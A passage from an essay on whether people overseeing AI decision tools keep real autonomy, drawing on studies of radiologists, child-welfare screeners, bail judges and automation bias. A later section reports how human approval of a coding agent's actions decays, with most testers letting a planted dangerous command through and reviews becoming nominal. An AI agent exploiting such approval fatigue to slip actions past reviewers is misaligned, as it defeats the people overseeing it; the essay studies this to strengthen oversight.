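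In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the AI's estimate as separate evidence pointed in the opposite direction from the correct reading, and seeing the estimate increased the average error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, a radiologist could at worst adjust her own estimate too little, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the remaining cases, she could adjust it too far, and the average error rose by 0.032.

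The researchers had told the radiologists that the system used only the X-ray, reported how accurate it was and shown them fifty examples of its output. Knowing that it used only the X-ray should have warned the radiologists against counting the image twice, but they apparently didn't make the connection. The officer could easily make the same mistake. If she notices a missing payslip and then sees a recommendation to refuse, she may think she has two reasons for refusal, when the missing payslip is why the system recommended it.

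On average, 48% of the radiologists did better when they had the AI's advice. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts which radiologists improve. But Martin (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found larger gains among radiologists who had a more accurate idea of how often they were right. A benefits agency could give its officers this kind of information about themselves by telling them how their past decisions turned out.

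Showing people more about the AI's reasoning may help less. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several ways of presenting AI predictions to physicians, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. With every method, physicians did much worse when the AI was wrong than when it was right, and they did about as badly on those cases with no AI at all. The cases the AI gets wrong may be harder for everyone, and a saliency map adds no new information about the patient.

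### A faulty score in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and help decide which to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The score is meant to reflect how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong values, many of them zeros, so some of the displayed scores were wrong.

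De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to see whether staff followed the wrong scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

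Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They caught some at the top of the scale, where the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory" and only a supervisor could waive it. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label, but 57% of those given it by mistake. Below that level, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected for inflated scores.

Their main explanation is that staff had other information about the case. Staff heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history when the score did not reflect it. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to think they didn't need to open the records.

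No group of staff worked without the records, so we can't tell from the study how much difference the records made. The study's benchmark is also a problem, because the corrected score is only a prediction. And the staff may not have suspected that anything was wrong. Someone who decides partly from the call and the records will depart from a faulty score more often than from a sound one, even without asking whether the score is faulty.

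The tool still influenced staff. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The call and the records probably limited the damage when the score was wrong. The officer who sees only a name and a recommendation has no such protection, because if her system starts reading every income as zero, nothing on her screen will show the error.

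### What the score leaves out

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, visited the same office to study how staff used the score. They spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. How much these workers relied on the tool depended partly on what they knew about a family beyond what was in its data, and partly on what they believed the tool could do. The workers also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it.

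Another reason for caution was that the tool's prediction differed from the decision staff had to make. The tool predicts events such as a child's removal from home. A call screener has to decide whether a report needs an investigation now, which also depends on what the caller has just described and whether someone visited the family recently. What a score measures is a fact about the system that workers need to know even when the score is perfectly accurate.

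Workers also discounted some of the facts behind the score. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker dismisses a prison term from ten years ago as irrelevant to the family's situation today. The researchers found that, intentionally or not, staff decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool had no significant effect on racial disparities in the county's decisions. These findings are compatible because the first compares staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone, while the second compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced.

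Caseworkers elsewhere give similar reasons. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked contextual knowledge. They rarely changed a decision to match the score.

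These explanations seem sincere, but they aren't evidence that the caseworkers made better decisions. Every score leaves something out, so a caseworker can always point to missing context, even when her decision is bad. To find out whether what she knows improves her decisions, someone has to compare their outcomes with those of the algorithm's decisions.

### Judges who all had the same report

Angelova and colleagues made that comparison for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges decide who stays in jail before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020.

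For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns a court officer had added. Judges usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of the information the judges had. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

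Evaluating these overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A judge who releases more people will also see more of them miss court, however good her judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. They could estimate the algorithm's results because the court assigns judges to cases almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and the behaviour of those defendants shows roughly how similar people would have behaved if stricter judges had released them.

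Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. These headline results were unchanged when the study was published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the 2023 version, they also tested a more sophisticated algorithm, and 95% of the judges did worse than that one.

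The better judges had no better reports than the worse judges, overrode the algorithm about as often, and made similar use of the facts that it used. To isolate the effect of the other facts, the researchers modeled how each group would have decided from the algorithm's inputs alone. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs. The information that the algorithm didn't use therefore seems to have improved the better judges' decisions and harmed those of the worse judges.

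The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the serious concerns noted in the report. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a violent offence, these judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

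Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges are imprecise, and their "high-skill" group excludes only judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm. But the main result doesn't depend on how they divided the judges, and it is evidence against the idea that people will use context well if they have it.

A recommendation can also influence a judge without telling her anything new. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may change the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge who releases someone against the recommendation might expect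 more blame if he is arrested again, and more facts about the defendant wouldn't remove that worry.

The default on a screen might have a similar effect. Allegheny County's human services department reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that its software preselects an investigation for reports it classes as high-risk and no investigation for those it classes as low-risk. Supervisors regularly override these defaults, so they evidently don't feel bound by them, but the overrides don't show how often supervisors would have decided differently if nothing had been preselected.

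### Deciding which cases to hand over

People can also use context before they see any advice, to choose which cases to leave to the AI. The officer made such a choice when she decided to rely on the system for simple renewals. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested how information about an AI system and about the task affects these choices. People and the AI performed better together when people had this information, and the kind of information they had affected what they handed over.

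One reason to expect this result is that the person and the AI system each have information the other lacks. *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of the study, points out that an AI system learns from its training data which cases are common and which are rare, while a person may know things about a case that the system has no access to. A person who doesn't know what the training data contained can't tell which cases are unusual for the system.

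Partial information about a system can be worse than none. *Enhancing AI Use* examined the effects of showing people how certain an AI was about each case beforehand and, afterwards, whether it had been right. Either kind of information alone could be useless or even harmful, but people shown both delegated more often and more effectively. An officer who sees that the system is "95% certain" doesn't know how much to trust that figure until she learns how often such recommendations are right. With only the results, as with any general error rate, she can't tell which claims to worry about.

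Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology data to work out who should decide each case, given the cost of mistakes and of radiologists' time. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if missing it costs less than about $100. If missing it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, but in most of those they shouldn't see the AI's estimate. People who combined the evidence correctly would work with the AI much more often.

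This result suggests that the information people need for autonomy can make their decisions less accurate. To get the best diagnoses from these radiologists, a hospital would sometimes have to withhold the AI's estimate from them, even though it is relevant and usually accurate. The hospital could at least tell them that it was doing so and why, and show them the estimate after they had committed to a diagnosis.

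### When does context improve an override?

The radiology experiment is the strongest evidence that context itself improves decisions, because it is the only one of these studies in which researchers gave the facts of the case to some professionals and not to others. Having those facts improved decisions by 4%. The child-welfare results are more striking, but they come from an accident in which everyone had the records. The bail study shows that the same facts can help one judge and mislead another.

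The facts that helped were ones the AI's output didn't already reflect. The radiologists' AI had no access to the patient's history, and the faulty score was missing part of the family's history. Radiologists gained less from the AI's own estimates, which overlapped with what they could see.

But a new fact is useful only to someone who knows how much it matters. A judge who sees an out-of-state address learns something the algorithm doesn't use, but she would decide better if she ignored it. Experience doesn't seem to be enough to teach people this. The better judges had no more years of it than the worse ones, though they were less likely to be former police officers. Few people can learn which of their hunches to trust without finding out how their decisions turned out, and a judge never finds out what the people she detained would have done if released.

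Changes in behaviour over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists who used an AI tool to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%, and patients' death rates didn't change. The radiologists might have learned when the tool was reliable, or stopped checking so carefully.

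The same study found that when radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those overrides may have been mistakes. In other cases, a real clot may have cleared up before the second scan.

Most of this research concerns facts about the case and the system. None of these studies varied what people knew about the consequences of each option or the alternatives available. That is a serious gap, because knowing they can ask for a missing payslip could help the benefits officer a lot.

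### When the AI does better anyway

A person can have valuable information even if her judgement is worse than the AI's. Given one patient with a disease and one without, the AI in the radiology experiment would rate the sick patient as more likely to have the disease about 85% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' would do so 88% of the time. The radiologists had information the AI lacked, but most of them lost the benefit when they tried to combine the AI's estimates with their own.

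An agency in this position could ask people for their information and have the system weigh it. The officer would enter that an applicant's sister had lent her the money, and the system would produce a new recommendation that nobody could override. Agarwal and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, in which radiologists report their own probabilities and the AI combines them with its estimate. They leave it for future work because people might change what they report to get the result they want. For example, an officer who thought the system was too harsh might describe every applicant's case as favourably as she could.

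The person's advantage may also shrink. A computer could use clinical histories, but the radiologists' AI lacked them because of privacy law and the work of preparing the records. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for generative AI. Their radiologists received a set of probabilities and couldn't reply. An officer using a language model could tell it about the loan and ask whether the deposit still mattered. This might stop her from counting the same evidence twice, or it might make it harder to tell which parts of the answer were based on facts she had supplied.

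Better average performance doesn't make it safe to remove people altogether, since averages are a poor guide to what happens when a system breaks. When Allegheny County's tool gave some families the wrong score, staff who could hear the calls and read the records still investigated many of the families it had scored too low. An agency with a very accurate system could reasonably discourage officers from overriding it on a hunch, while having some of them regularly decide claims from the file alone. If their decisions suddenly began to differ from the system's, the agency would know that something had changed.

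In several of these cases, accuracy and autonomy don't go together. The officer who supplies facts for the system to weigh may help it reach the right answer, but her own judgement doesn't settle the claim. A judge who detains someone because of an out-of-state address uses her own judgement to settle the case, but decides badly. On the Standard View, her autonomy may still be reduced because she is wrong about what the address shows, but on Taylor's view it is intact because nobody else controlled her decision.

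Either way, the judge's autonomy is a weak reason for letting her continue, because the defendant is the one who stays in jail. His interest in a correct decision is much stronger than her interest in making it. Autonomy is a stronger reason when a patient is choosing her own treatment. She may understand an accurate recommendation and reject it because she would rather keep her singing voice than live a little longer. A measure of agreement with the AI, or even of survival, would count her decision as a mistake.

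## Is information enough to make the choice real?

Suppose the benefits agency gives its officer all the contextual information she was missing. She can open every applicant's file, read about the kinds of claim the system gets wrong, see the consequences of a refusal and ask for missing documents. But the system recommends refusing 320 claims a day, and she has eight hours to review them, or 90 seconds each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she can read at most 48 a day. She will have to decide the other 272 much as she did when her screen showed only a name and a recommendation.

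In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and colleagues argue that clinicians need more than knowledge of a medical AI system to oversee it meaningfully. They also need time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Skill and the freedom to disagree without being penalised seem just as necessary, since information is useless to someone who can't interpret it.

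### Time and authority

The time the officer needs depends partly on how good her information is. Suppose she reads a file only when a payslip is missing. With the more reliable of the two signs described earlier, that happens in 125 of every 1,000 recommended refusals, so she would have 40 files a day, which would take her six hours and forty minutes to read. With the less reliable sign, it happens in 260 of every 1,000. She would then have 83 files a day, which would take nearly 14 hours, so she would have to approve or override many suspicious refusals without reading the files.

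More time wouldn't help someone who lacks authority. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Five were bank employees who had to tell customers whether a system had approved or denied their loans. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies were linked to natural disasters or medical insurance. They thought the system hadn't accounted for these circumstances, but they had few ways to record an exception or change the decision, so what they knew made no difference.

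Customers still expected the employees to explain the decisions. One employee had seen the system approve a customer and deny that customer's friend, whose situation was very similar, and could only apologise. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record". They call the wider problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to an AI system. The bank employees knew they weren't deciding the loans. If the arrangement misled anyone, it was the customers, who asked the person across the desk why the bank had turned them down.

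The six doctors in the study could overrule their systems, and mostly wanted help checking them. One radiologist wanted a warning whenever scan quality might limit the AI's performance. Lee and colleagues caution that each arrangement came mainly from one industry, so they can't tell how much of the difference is due to authority and how much to the nature of banking or medicine.

### The cost of disagreeing

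A person can have the authority to disagree and still have good reason not to use it. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Crew members at a chain said a person came in to check that they were following the automated schedule.

Larger penalties can push professionals to act against their own opinion of a system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, which scores patients for possible opioid addiction, risk a reputation as "overprescribers" and may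 lose their licences.

A doctor might believe that her patient needs the drug but refuse to prescribe it because she fears losing her licence. Her judgement about what would happen to her, rather than about what the patient needed, would then decide the treatment. On Taylor's view, she lacks autonomy only if whoever set the penalty meant to control her decision. A regulator that punishes certain prescriptions presumably wants doctors to write fewer of them. An agency that asks officers to fill in a long form for every override may not intend to discourage overrides, even if the form does.

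It is reasonable to ask someone to justify an override, but if approvals need no justification, agreeing with the system is always easier. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that such rules make the system's output the standard against which people must defend their own judgement. An agency could avoid this by asking officers for reasons in a random sample of decisions, whether they approved or overrode the system's output.

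Disagreeing with the system can also cause problems for other people. A supply chain analyst in Lee and colleagues' study complained that workers who ignored the system's output spoiled the plan for everyone else. An employer may be right to insist that people follow the schedule. It should then tell them the schedule is an instruction, rather than give them an override button they will get into trouble for using.

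### Skill that fades with use of the system

The officer's skill may decline even if her file, her authority and her workload stay the same. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study at a hospital system that had introduced software for planning radiation treatment. The 42 participants included radiation oncologists, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out the details of each plan. The software made planning about 15% faster.

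One dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. A couple of them took longer than they used to when the researchers asked them to make a plan without the AI. One physicist said they sometimes doubted themselves even when they disagreed with the software.

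Most of this evidence is self-reported. The study had no comparison group working without the software, and the planning exercise was informal. Drafting fewer plans may also be sensible when the first one is good. But several people in different jobs described the same decline, and they had little reason to exaggerate it.

Losing a skill isn't always bad, as when a programmer writes better code with an assistant than she did alone. It matters more for someone whose job is to catch the assistant's mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. An officer might therefore lose most of her ability to judge claims over a year, even though she still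 has the same information and authority.

Some of the cancer specialists took precautions against losing their skill. One made a plan without the AI every week, and another's team tried to guess the AI's output before running it. The hospital did not require either habit, and they may not help new staff, who need to acquire the skill before they can maintain it.

### Following the system despite the evidence

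People sometimes follow an automated cue despite available evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1992 flight simulator experiment, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. An officer shows the weak form if she has time to read the file but approves the refusal without opening it. She shows the strong form if she reads the file, sees evidence that the applicant qualifies, and approves the refusal anyway because she trusts the system more.

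People sometimes abandon their own judgement in favour of an AI's. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, they dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved their accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38 they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. In another experiment, people had to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among those who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an AI supposedly advised it. The same advice had no significant effect when the researchers attributed it to an expert.

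Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak bias as negligence. They claim that only strong bias interferes with autonomy, and give three arguments for this. In the first, a radiologist's AI system classifies a spot on a lung as benign. The radiologist notices the spot's spiky edges and the patient's history of smoking, both well-known warning signs, and concludes that the spot is probably not benign. But the radiologist considers the system the better authority and sends the patient home without follow-up. This conflicts with the radiologist's own judgement, and on theories like Christman's, people don't act autonomously when they act on beliefs they could easily recognise as inconsistent.

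The three authors concede that this argument works only for someone confident in her judgement. A radiologist who is unsure, and believes the system is usually right, can defer to it without inconsistency. So they also argue that autonomy requires being able to revise one's beliefs. One error needn't reduce anyone's trust in a good system, but if a person repeatedly gives up correct answers for the system's wrong ones and trusts it as much as before, we have reason to doubt that she is using this ability. Their last argument relies on theories on which autonomy requires certain attitudes towards oneself. Someone who defers despite contrary evidence may have stopped regarding herself as entitled to decide, often because her workplace treats the system as the authority.

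The argument about revising beliefs seems the strongest, but it applies to a series of decisions and is little help in judging any single one. Only 38 of the pathologists' 67 changes counted as automation bias, because the AI was correct in the other 29. The pathologists couldn't tell these cases apart when they changed their minds, and may have had the same reasons in both kinds of case. It would be odd if someone lost her autonomy only when the AI turned out to be wrong.

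Weak bias also seems to reduce autonomy. The officer who never opens the file hasn't used her own judgement to settle whether the applicant qualifies, while the officer who reads it and defers has at least considered the question. Jovchevski and colleagues could reply that the first officer was able to govern her decision. That is true, but she didn't govern it. If she had decided for good reasons to rely on the system for simple renewals, she would at least have governed that policy, but an officer who skips the file out of habit hasn't made that decision either.

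### The reviewer with no time to check

Jovchevski and colleagues say that a person can have automation bias only if contrary evidence is accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise her role requires could recognise it if she made the effort. If the workload or the design of the system makes checking unreasonably difficult, her errors have another cause. On their account, then, the officer with 90 seconds per claim has no automation bias. They apply the same reasoning to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to produce lists of possible targets in Gaza. There is evidence that analysts sometimes approved targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting wrongful deaths to misuse of the system, to the extent that the analysts had no time to check.

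This is a sensible way to assign fault, since it would be unfair to accuse someone of ignoring evidence she had no chance to read. But being blameless doesn't mean she was in control of her decisions. By this definition, an agency could eliminate automation bias by making its officers too busy to check anything, but this wouldn't give them any more autonomy over the claims.

The distinction therefore helps to separate a fault in the person from a fault in the arrangement, though the applicant gets an unchecked refusal either way. An officer with 90 seconds has faux autonomy because she lacks something she needs to judge the claim, whereas an officer who has an hour but leaves the file unopened has what she needs and doesn't use it.

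The line is also hard to draw in practice. With five minutes, an officer might find a decisive letter on the first page of a file but miss a contradiction on page thirty. Or she might get into the habit of approving claims quickly during a backlog and keep doing so after it clears. Lack of time and bias can also occur together. In the pathology study, time pressure didn't make experts accept wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates considerably worse when they did.

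### Physicians and a failing AI

One possible remedy is to ask people to form their own view first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* and published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

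The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set it to be correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

In the first stage, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI. Their accuracy fell as the AI got worse, reaching 58% in the last stage. From the second stage on, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

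In the last stage, participants who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Half of the recordings were normal, so guessing would have produced about 50%. The first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the trial, so the problem arose when they revised those answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their initial answers had still fallen, and the researchers suggest that the AI's stated accuracy may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

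That doubt was not entirely unreasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and thinks that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is:

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%.

Given what the researchers had told her, a participant should usually accept the AI's answer. On the same assumptions, her own answer should differ from the AI's only about 22% of the time, compared with 80% if the AI is always wrong. The frequent disagreements should have made her suspect that the 96% accuracy figure no longer held, yet only eight of the 24 participants who judged first noticed the decline, even when asked. This fits Jovchevski and colleagues' argument about people failing to revise their beliefs. Participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03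 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The trial has limits. The stages always came in the same order, an AI that is wrong every time is unrealistic, and the mismatched images may have confused people in the last stage. Participants also couldn't examine a patient or consult a medical history. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on people to correct a system just because they form their own judgment first. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend combining prompts for reflection with defeaters, which are warnings that a particular output may be unreliable. The participants were prompted to reflect but got few such warnings. A running count of their disagreements with the AI might have helped.

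### Telling review from a formality

People who use AI agents face a similar problem many times an hour. Agents carry out tasks in steps, such as editing files and running commands, and often ask the user to approve a step first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user must then both get the task done and judge whether each step is safe. She may have to follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appear faster than she can read. After enough requests, she develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying close attention.

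Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and in each session changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

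The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also making a case for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the testers could see and refuse the command, and most of them let it through.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans may be worse or leave more room for personal preference, but users may also find it easier to judge whether a plan is what they want than to judge the fortieth command in a row. Mitchell and colleagues, who are highly critical of how companies design agents, recommend grouping related actions for review and saving people's attention for decisions that need it. A user who approves a plan and leaves routine commands to an automated check makes fewer decisions, but she may use her own judgement in more of them.

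Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that an organisation's reviewers may have stopped reviewing: they spend less time on each approval while approving just as often, spend no longer on complicated cases, disagree less over time, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for banks in which an agent counts as operating under human approval only if the logs show that people take time over its proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings.

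None of these measures is reliable alone. With the system that wrongly recommends refusing 100 claims in every 1,000, an officer who overrides only 30 recommendations must have missed at least 70 errors. But an officer who overrides 100 might have corrected every error, or might have chosen claims at random and made things worse. Review times are just as ambiguous, because an expert may need only seconds to settle an easy claim.

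Planted errors are more informative because the organisation knows the right answer. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally inserting a wrong action for approval and intercepting it before it takes effect. A benefits agency could invent applicants who plainly qualify and have the system recommend refusing them. If an officer refuses most of them, the agency has strong evidence that her review is nominal, though it would still have to find out why. She may be afraid of her supervisor if she reads each file for ten minutes and never overrides the system, or have too many claims if she approves every recommendation in five seconds.

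Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to rate performance. People also change their behaviour to suit what is being measured. An officer who knows that the agency is timing her can leave a file open while she does something else, and one with a quota of overrides may pick them at random. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend changing the job as well, with regular breaks, practice without the AI and no productivity targets that reward quick approval.

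They also warn against treating approval as evidence that an agent did well. Developers who train agents on tired users' approvals may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and so make the next round of review harder.

### Should responsibility follow the signature?

When a nominal reviewer lets a serious mistake through, her name is on the record. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technological system in a similar way, by absorbing the blame for its failure.

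Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and had saved money by skimping on valve tests.

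Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them alone hides the role of the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. The same could happen to the benefits officer. If a newspaper reported that the agency had wrongly cut off a disabled tenant, the agency could truthfully reply that an officer had approved the refusal, without mentioning the 90 seconds.

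Holding the person who signs responsible has some merit, because the public then knows whom to ask and the person has a reason to be careful. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments in which people made fewer errors with automated aids when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But accountability reduces errors only if being careful would help. Threatening to blame an officer won't give her time to read the file. She may start overriding the AI at random, or leave her job.

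Responsibility should therefore depend mostly on the ability to judge. If the officer had the file, had the time and skill to read it, was free to decide either way and had no reason to fear disagreeing, she is at fault for approving a refusal without looking at the file. If any of these conditions was missing, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever could have provided it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians may need to share accountability with hospitals and developers, who are better placed to notice a failing system because they can monitor its results across many patients.

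Whether an officer is to blame for not knowing how the system fails depends on who was responsible for her ignorance. An officer who skips the training is still to blame, because she chose not to be able to judge. The blame falls on the agency if it provides no training, since it made that choice for her. Excusing ignorance in every case could encourage it, because officers could avoid blame by never learning how the system fails and agencies could protect their staff by telling them nothing.

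An officer who knows she can't judge a claim but signs anyway is also partly to blame, because her signature suggests that someone checked it. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could have declined to sign, or told a supervisor, without risking her job. The agency could make this easier by adding a third button, "not reviewed", and recording how long she had the file open. Its records would then show which refusals an officer had actually judged.

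## Can people feel in charge when they lack the information to be?

Suppose nine in ten officers at the benefits agency say in a survey that they make their own decisions about claims. The survey measures perceived autonomy, which is how much control people report having. An officer can sincerely report plenty of control over refusals she had no way to judge, so the agency couldn't use this figure as proof that people are still in charge.

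Neither side in the dispute about ignorance could accept the survey as proof, because faux autonomy can feel exactly like genuine autonomy, at least until something goes wrong. On the Standard View, someone who doesn't know she is missing a deal-breaker may feel just as much in charge as someone who knows everything relevant. On Taylor's view, the patient whose physician lied to him lacked autonomy, though he presumably felt in charge too.

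### Feeling like the source of one's actions

Feeling in charge has value even when the feeling is inaccurate. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people have basic psychological needs for competence, relationships with others and autonomy, which it defines as experiencing one's actions as starting with oneself. Studies of work have linked this experience to motivation, job satisfaction and a sense that the work is meaningful, so an employer has reason to care about it.

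Having options is only one way to meet the need for autonomy. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) distinguishes endorsing one's actions as an expression of oneself from the sense of agency, the feeling that one can influence outcomes. A nurse who must wash her hands before seeing each patient may endorse the rule so fully that she never feels forced. A debt collector may know that his calls make people pay and still feel that the job has nothing to do with who he is.

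Because endorsement matters so much, the theory emphasizes what psychologists call a meaningful rationale. When a manager has to ask for something dull or unwelcome, explaining why it matters can help people accept the task as their own. The agency might tell its officers that checking refusals protects families from losing their rent by mistake. An officer who believes this may check claims willingly and feel she is doing so for her own reasons.

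But the rationale only explains why she should check refusals, and she still needs the file to know whether this applicant qualifies. The rationale would affect her feelings in the same way if it were false and the agency had added the check only to have someone to blame. So an organisation can meet much of an officer's need to feel autonomous without giving her anything that helps her judge a claim.

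### How much choice does the feeling require?

*Give Me a Choice* reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second videos, each showing the drone's camera view and sensor readings. Towards the end of each video, the drone got into trouble, for example because of strong wind or a low battery. The participant then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as landing or flying higher. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI system greyed out all but four, two or one of them. In the first nine videos, one action would save the drone, and the system never greyed it out.

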